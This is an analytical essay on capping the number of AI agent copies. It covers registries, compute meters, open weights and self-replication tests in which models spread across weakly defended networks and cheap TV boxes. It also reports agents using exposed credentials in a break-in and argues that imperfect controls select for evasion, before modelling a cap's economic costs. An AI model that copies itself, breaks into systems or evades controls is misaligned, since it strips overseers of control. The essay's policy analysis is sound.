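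Software could easily handle the number of entries in a registry of agents. If a company kept 30,000 agents running and replaced each one every hour, it would make 720,000 entries a day. But an owner could run many agents under one registration. Websites that wanted to exclude unregistered agents would also have to tell agents from people, so human visitors might have to prove who they are too.

A registry also depends on agents using their own identities. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used login credentials that Hugging Face had left exposed, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't detect unusual activity until 19 July, and only later connected it to the break-in. A registry might have helped trace the agents sooner, but it wouldn't have kept them out.

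These controls cover some of one another's gaps. A compute meter can reveal that an owner is running too many instances from one weight file, and a provider can cut off agents that consist of text. But they all rely on a company that the law can reach, such as a data centre, a developer or a bank.

### Open models and cheap devices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so secure storage can no longer prevent copying. People can also run the model privately, without an account that a provider could close. A government could still regulate the larger computers on which people run open models, and it could forbid future releases.

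In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and that December the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. On either estimate, a rule that covered only closed models would keep a new ability out of general circulation for less than a year. The gap may matter even less for self-replication, because a model needs only a certain level of skill to spread, and once an open model reaches that level, it is irrelevant how far ahead the closed ones are.

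In 2026 tests, AI models copied themselves across simplified or weakly defended networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models on one such test rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Anthropic warned in October that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, but critics doubted that its results would hold under real conditions.

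That was still roughly the position in mid-November. TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* describes AI worms, programs that spread from one computer to another, as experiments that no one has encountered in the field. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that month, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suspicion that superintelligent AI was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to technical faults instead.

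Limits on copying would be hardest to enforce on cheap devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on fifteen Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. The set-up generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. That is very slow, but no list of licensed data centres would include such a set-up, and the owners of fifteen hijacked boxes might never notice that a model was running on them.

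For now, the models that can spread don't fit on such devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in Anthropic's tests to complete the whole copying cycle. The simulated devices were too small for GLM-5.2, so it had to run on a separate server. Those devices had an open port that required no login. Anthropic roughly estimates that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

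The separate server matters for enforcement because somebody can switch it off. If a replicator ran entirely on hijacked devices, there might be "no single place to shut it down", according to Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026).

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw some "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. These are good reasons not to expect an outbreak this winter, but they are less reassuring about a permanent quota, which would have to work against whatever small models can do in ten years.

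Internet providers would still have some power over hijacked devices, because they can cut off infected customers. The best-known precedent is Mirai, a program that took over cameras and routers from 2016 onwards. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that quarantine by the internet provider cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customer. If the clearing was steady, about 16.5% and 9% of the remaining infected devices were cleared each day, respectively.

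Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects a replicator to double roughly once a day at first. If providers removed 16.5% of the copies daily, the number would still grow by about 67% a day. Removing copies at that rate would shrink the population only if it would otherwise take longer than 3.8 days to double. Mirai was easy to remove because it ran only in a device's working memory and a restart deleted it, but an agent could save itself to permanent storage. However, any replicator slows down as it runs out of vulnerable devices, and providers could act faster in an emergency than they did against Mirai.

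### Antibiotics and the evolution of evasion

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues predict that attempts to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade them, unless the control is "100% efficient". They therefore want complete control over AI reproduction. Antibiotics select for resistance in the same way. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, and the few resistant ones survive and multiply with less competition. The more widely doctors use the drug, the more common resistance becomes.

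For the comparison to hold, skill at evading control must meet Lewontin's three conditions, as it could among escaped agents on hijacked machines. There is already some evidence on one of these, inheritance. Digital Trends reports that when instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read notes left by earlier instances, their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Know-how can therefore accumulate across generations. But the report doesn't mention removing unsuccessful instances, so the improvement may have happened without selection.

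An imperfect control could wipe out a small escape of AI agents but fail against a large one, which is a strong argument for acting early. Suppose one agent in a million can evade a particular control. If 1,000 agents escape, the chance that at least one of them can evade it is 0.1%. Among a million agents the chance is 63%, and among ten million it is almost certain that at least one can.

Meters, secure storage and registries might reinforce one another, as the drugs doctors combine to treat tuberculosis do. If one bacterium in a million resists each of three drugs, and resistance to one doesn't help against the others, only one in a million million million resists all three. But an agent that is good at breaking into computers might defeat all three safeguards with the same skill, so the chance of all three failing would be a good deal higher than if they failed independently.

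Evading the limits also puts an agent at a disadvantage. Drug-resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than other bacteria when the drug is absent, and similarly, an agent hiding on fifteen TV boxes gets far less done than one in a data centre. Enforcement that pushed evaders onto bad hardware would leave them slow and short of resources, even if it never eliminated them.

The comparison fits authorised copies less well, because their owners do most of the evading. A firm that splits into ten subsidiaries to collect ten quotas may outgrow an honest rival, and other firms will imitate it. Tax rules have the same problem, but governments keep collecting taxes by closing loopholes as they find them. A quota would need similar maintenance, because in the two-type model even slight evasion can eventually let a favoured type take over.

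### Malware and the record of defence

Boudry accepts the point about antibiotics but, drawing on a comparison with computer viruses, expects an arms race without a final winner. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses rewrite their own code to stay hidden. But defenders have caught up each time, long before every computer was infected, and decades of computer viruses have produced no real catastrophe. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, likewise calls the threat less novel than it seems.

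Boudry makes one exception, for a rogue AI with a slight lead that could improve itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond. Such an AI might win for good, but he finds this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey.

The record on malware is reassuring only if AI replicators share the weaknesses that make malware manageable. A conventional worm behaves much the same on every machine, so a single patch can stop it everywhere. TecnoAndroid explains that an AI worm could examine each device and look for whatever weakness it has. Ordinary malware also usually depends on a person to write the next version, and many botnets take orders from servers that the police can seize, but an AI replicator might need neither the person nor the servers.

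A self-replicating agent would spread more slowly than a virus and be easier to spot, because a language model needs far more memory and computing power. Defenders can also run better models on better hardware than an agent running on stolen TV boxes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may have to release agents of their own. If those defensive agents copied themselves between machines, a strict ban on self-replication would outlaw them too.

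The analogy with parasites holds as long as replicators need people. A parasite that kills its host usually loses its home, and AI systems depend on humans to run power stations and repair networks. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research instead describes competition, in which AI systems and humans use the same resources and an efficient replicator eventually takes what people need to survive. Competitors sometimes drive one another extinct, and Boudry concedes that early humans did this to many large animals. He replies that those animals could not match human intelligence, while feral AIs would face tame AIs on the human side. His reply is reasonable if the tame AIs are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain tame.

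Boudry is partly answering a different question from Müller and colleagues. Defenders have prevented malware from causing a catastrophe without controlling how much of it exists. The botnet Kimwolf alone infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. The defenders' record is encouraging for people who mainly want to avoid disaster, but it's a poor precedent for a quota, which requires officials to know roughly how many copies exist. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers advise making systems harder to infect while preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", so they seem to expect a similar outcome with AI.

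### Existing rules and commitments

Several public statements and rules already mention self-replication. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on red lines for AI, including that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

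The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its supporting material gives as one example a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

Both texts concern what a system *can* do, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never tried. On a literal reading, some models may already have crossed it in the 2026 tests, depending on how much help from the test set-up counts as human assistance. To enforce either text, a government would first need the kind of measurable threshold that Rana and Singh call for.

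The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no limit on how many copies of a model developers may run. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists the capability to self-replicate among the things they should consider. They also agree to protect the model's weights from theft, including by the model itself.

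AI companies' safety frameworks have treated self-replication differently. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, included a warning threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 placed autonomous replication in a research category, for risks the company studies without setting fixed thresholds. Live in the Future, a website that criticises both companies, says Anthropic has also removed self-replication from its highest safety triggers. It argues that the companies relaxed their rules just as their models got better at copying themselves.

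The timing looks bad, but a company could reasonably decide to track the underlying skills, such as hacking, instead of self-replication, which combines them. Shanghai AI Laboratory still tracks self-replication separately. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of five main dimensions of risk, alongside cyber attacks, manipulation, deception and uncontrolled AI research.

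All of these texts deal with copying that humans haven't authorised, and none limits the copies a company orders for itself. A developer could approve a million new agents without breaking any of these rules on copying, whatever the agents' values and however much they changed the overall population. No government appears to have a quota, permit or deposit for authorised copies of AI agents. The nearest equivalents are export restrictions on advanced chips, which limit how many agents a country can run but serve other purposes, and the usage limits that AI companies set for commercial reasons.

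Existing rules therefore cover only the copies that are hardest to find, which makes sense if the main danger is escape. Regulators have so far done nothing about the danger Hendrycks fears, which is that customers and companies will gradually select for worse values. They could start with agents that run on commercial services, which are the easiest to count because billing records would cover most of them.

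A quota in one country would push copying into others, so any serious limit on the number of agents would need international agreement, including between the United States and China. Someone would also have to inspect data centres and cancel permits in every country. That enforcer could decide which companies and armies get digital workers, and might exempt its own. An agreement would have to restrain the enforcer as well as the owners of agents, for instance by having rival states run inspections jointly.

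## What limits on copying would cost the economy

Even if rival states could agree on a limit and enforce it together, it would make each AI agent more expensive. A developer pays once to train a model, then pays only for the computing power to run each instance. Suppose that training costs $1 billion, running an instance costs $2,000 a year, and the developer replaces the model after a year. To cover both costs, each instance must earn $102,000 if there are 10,000 of them, but only $3,000 if there are a million.

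Copying also lets an owner use only the best workers. Employers who hire people have to accept differences in intelligence and conscientiousness, whereas the owner of AI systems can copy the best performer at a given running cost (Erdil and Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, 2023). Running costs will probably fall too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), if computing costs fall by three quarters each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years, though costs could fall more slowly if developers spend much of the new computing power on research. A fixed limit would prevent more copies as agents become cheaper.

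### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what might happen if nobody limited the number of machine workers. He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

A is the level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L is labour, the sum of human labour (H) and the labour of machines that can do human jobs (U). Because L is a sum, a machine worker can directly replace a human one. Ordinary computers make both more productive.

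Wages rise with output per person as long as machine workers are too expensive to build. Once building them is profitable, investors keep adding more until a machine worker earns no more than it costs, and wages then fall along with computer prices. Hanson assumes these prices halve every two years. With cautious values for the exponents in his model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and 45% afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human and account for a fifth of labour's former weight in production, the doubling time is 27 months.

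According to the same equation, if a government permanently fixed the number of machine workers, growth would fall back to between 3.5% and 4.3% a year. The economy would keep the output of the machines it already had but lose almost all of the extra growth. A cap that rose by 10% a year would eventually allow growth of nearly 9%.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies similar reasoning to brain emulations, or "ems", and reaches more extreme numbers. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. He also expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital. He bases the doubling time on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates.

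The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that Hanson's claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson doesn't have. That objection seems fair. Hanson's earlier paper cited a projection from historical trends, with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, and it hasn't.

Hanson's claim about wages is easier to defend, because it depends mostly on cheap copies and competition. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he assumes that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other." A legal cap on copies would have much the same effect as organising, since there would be fewer workers and each would earn more.

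### Cutting AI labour to a tenth

How much a cap costs depends on how quickly additional agents become less useful. Suppose that output varies with AI labour to the power 0.6 and that all other inputs stay fixed. If a cap cuts AI labour to a tenth, the share of output that remains is

0.1^0.6 = 0.25

Output falls by less than AI labour does because owners give up the least valuable work first. Average output per agent rises to two and a half times its previous level. A milder cap that halves AI labour leaves 66% of output.

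A cap set at the current number of AI agents costs the economy nothing on the day it starts. But if the number would otherwise double every year, the economy would be about a third smaller after one year than without the cap, and seven eighths smaller after five years.

These figures could be too high or too low. The loss can be much smaller if output also depends on tasks that agents can't do, at least while people still do a large share of the work. It is larger if a growing AI workforce would have led people to build more factories and power stations.

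### Tasks that agents cannot do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output. Jones (2026) calls these tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

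Weak links limit what agents can add, but the gain can still be very large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which humans keep a share f of all tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) / ρ)

where ρ is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. If the elasticity is one half, ρ is −1. With a tenth of tasks left to humans, output rises 100-fold, partly because people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

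With a cap, the quantity of AI labour is finite. The table shows the effect of a tenfold cut in AI labour in the same model, again with an elasticity of one half. It gives AI labour as a multiple of the labour each task had before automation.

| Share of tasks left to humans | Output left when AI labour falls from 1,000 to 100 | Output left when it falls from 100 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 85% |
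| 25% | 90% | 51% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |

Weak links alone don't ensure that a cap on copying costs the economy little. The cap reduces output by only 2% when humans still do half of all tasks and agents are very plentiful. But when humans do a tenth of tasks and agents are scarcer, it reduces output by 81%, more than in the simple example.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model with weak links to American economic history. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. The results are preliminary, and they identified the tasks that firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call heroic. The gap between the two results is probably more informative than either date.

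*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that human labour could persist because automating some work takes too much of a limited supply of computing power, or because no amount of computing power can do certain essential physical tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the bottleneck. On that account, firms that add agents without adding people to check them get work that looks useful but isn't. If that's right, a cap close to the number of agents that people can supervise would cost the economy little and might raise useful output.

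### Capital that would have grown too

A larger AI workforce produces more, and people can invest part of the extra output in buildings, machines and power, which raises output further. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a multiplier effect of capital accumulation. Suppose output depends on AI labour to the power 0.6 and capital to the power 0.4. If capital is fixed, cutting AI labour to a tenth leaves about a quarter of output. If capital stays in proportion to output, both eventually fall to a tenth. If capital has an exponent of only 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 belongs to land, which investment can't increase, about 14% of output is left.

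Erdil and Besiroglu study an economy in which investment creates both AI workers and other capital. Even without any technological progress, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. At 2023 hardware prices, and with a common estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, such a system would cost about $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. A fixed cap on AI workers would stop this kind of growth altogether, because investors would keep adding machines for the same number of workers to use, and each machine would add less than the one before.

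Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. Output in that economy rises linearly with computing power, so cutting computing power to a tenth would eventually reduce output by nearly nine tenths. A cap on the number of instances would reduce output less if owners could put the same computing power into fewer, larger agents.

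These models differ mostly in whether humans keep some of the essential work. As long as they do, a shortage of people soon limits what extra agents can add. When AI can do all of it, human labor no longer limits output, and each agent that a cap prevents would have added nearly as much as the last. A cap is therefore likely to cost the economy least while agents can do only part of the work. It becomes expensive when they can do nearly everything, which is also when their values would matter most. Jones gives one reason to act earlier, since weak links may speed up the risks even as they delay the gains. An agent that can only write software could still do enormous damage if someone used it to hack the financial system.

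### Evidence from software development

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because developers adopted AI agents early and record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more finished releases.

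People still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, well below the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for capital and labour in the United States. At 0.25, the 100-fold gain in their example shrinks to about 22-fold. The estimate comes from stages of work in one industry and may not hold for a whole economy, but it suggests that people who supervise agents are hard to replace with more agents.

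Demand for software didn't keep up with the supply of new apps. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found no obvious increase in the creation of new software packages since ChatGPT appeared. But popular packages about AI had 21 to 26 releases a year, compared with about ten for other popular packages.

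These results may understate what agents will eventually add. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to reach users and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't see most software that companies write for internal use. But developers aren't reliable judges of their own gains. In a METR trial that Quartz describes, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered the evidence unreliable.

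None of this work tested what happens when a company runs more copies of the same agent, which is what a cap would prevent. But it suggests that 75% is far too high an estimate of the loss from a tenfold cut for software today. Anthropic's staff already receive more output from their agents than they can comfortably read. The loss would be larger if agents also took over reviewing and releasing code.

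### Comparing the costs of different limits

A cap on all instances directly reduces the amount of work agents can do. The other limits mostly make that work slower or a little worse. The table applies illustrative numbers for each limit to the example that uses a power of 0.6.

| Limit | Assumption | Output left |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-replication alone | Waiting for approval takes 1% of agents' working time | 99% |
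| Quota per lineage | The best lineage is 20% more productive than the rest and may do only a tenth of the work | 91% |
| Approval for new variants | New variants double agents' productivity every year, and review takes three months | 90% |
| Cap on all instances | The number of agents falls to a tenth | 25% |

A ban on self-replication costs little if owners can order the same copies themselves, but it could cost a lot if it also covered ordinary delegation. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects copies that last less than a day to do most of the work, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. If approvals made such copies impractical, the same money would buy only a third to a half as much AI labour, and output would fall to between 52% and 66% of what it would otherwise be. Exempting delegation would keep the ban affordable but weaken it as a check on selection.

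A lineage quota forces customers to use agents that are worse or that suit them less well. This loss is small when several good lineages exist and large when one is far ahead. The quota also gives up some of the savings from copying, since several companies have to pay for training when one could have served everybody. In the opening example, a limit of 10,000 instances added $99,000 to what each instance had to earn.

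A rule requiring approval for new variants would still allow unlimited copies of anything already approved. A constant approval delay of three months keeps agents about 16% less productive than they could be, but the gap doesn't widen. The gap would widen if reviewers fell further behind every year, or if a government allowed only exact copies. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though existing machines kept improving. Agents would need new variants to take on many new tasks, so a permanent freeze on variants might eventually cost the economy more than a generous cap on copying.

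### Limits in one firm or one country

A company that limits how many copies of its AI agent it runs has to charge more for each one, because it spreads its training costs over fewer of them. Customers can then move to a rival that has no limit. If the rival's agents are more ruthless, the company has given up revenue and increased the ruthless agents' share of the market.

How much a limit on copying would shrink a country's economy depends on which growth model is right. If two countries started with economies of the same size, and one allowed free copying while the other fixed its number of machine workers, the first economy would be nearly eight times as large as the second after five years, based on Hanson's figures. The difference would be much smaller if weak links persist. If free copying only raised growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, the economy of the country with the limit would be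 about 22% smaller after 50 years. Governments might accept that for greater safety, but few would accept an economy about one-eighth the size of a military rival's.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay AI's economic effects but is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect it to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. Those bans were meant to protect England's advantage over other countries, however. A country that limits its own copying of AI agents would be giving up an advantage, so its government would face pressure to repeal the limit even if nobody broke it.

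A country that limits copying on its own might not even protect its workers' wages, because its firms could buy the same services from agents abroad and wages would follow the foreign price. To prevent this, the government would also have to tax or block imported AI services.

### Who would gain from a cap

If all countries adopted a cap, total output would fall, but some people could still be better off. Suppose 150 million humans and 1.5 billion agents do the same work equally well. Output is proportional to total labour raised to the power 0.6, and agents initially earn what they cost to run, as in Hanson's model. A cap then cuts the number of agents to 150 million, while land and other capital stay fixed.

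| Where output goes | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Human wages | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| Owners of land and other capital | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| Profits of permit holders | 0 | 5.3 |
| Cost of running agents | 54.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 100 | 36.0 |

Wages nearly double. Total output falls by 64%, but much of the lost output had only paid for agents' hardware and electricity. Income after running costs falls by about a third, from 45.5 to 30.5.

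Under a cap, owners of land and other capital lose almost five times as much as workers gain. If a government instead allowed free copying and taxed those owners at 13%, it could give workers the same increase and still leave the owners with more than twice what they would have under the cap. Transfers therefore look better than a cap, provided workers have enough political power to keep them and digital minds don't claim most of the money. A cap also needs political support, and the owners would have more reason to fight it than to fight the tax.

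Workers might not keep their wage gains from the cap in the long run. If investors build capital in proportion to the workforce, a smaller workforce ends up with less capital. Each worker then has the same tools as without the cap, and wages return to about the same level too. A cap can keep wages higher permanently if land or other natural resources are scarce, because fewer agents compete for them. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall with full automation, depending on the importance of natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

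Other economists disagree about how badly workers would do without a cap. Restrepo expects average wages to stay above their pre-AGI level, even as labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Epoch AI argues that wages could plausibly fall below what a person needs to live on. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes scenarios from Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. In Hanson's model, people can become much richer while wages collapse, but only if they own a steady share of the capital. Someone with no savings would therefore have a much better reason to support a cap than someone with a large pension fund.

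A cap can also hurt workers. When agents do tasks that complement human work, more agents make each person's work more valuable. In the economy where humans keep half of all tasks, cutting AI labour from 100 to 10 lowers human wages by 28%. A cap introduced to protect jobs would therefore harm workers as long as agents mostly help people rather than replace them.

Permit holders gain in the example because each remaining agent earns about twice what it costs to run. If the government auctioned the permits, it could collect most of that profit and pay it out to the public. If it instead gave the permits free to companies that already run agents, those companies would have a reason to lobby for a tight cap, regardless of how the cap affected wages or the agents' values.
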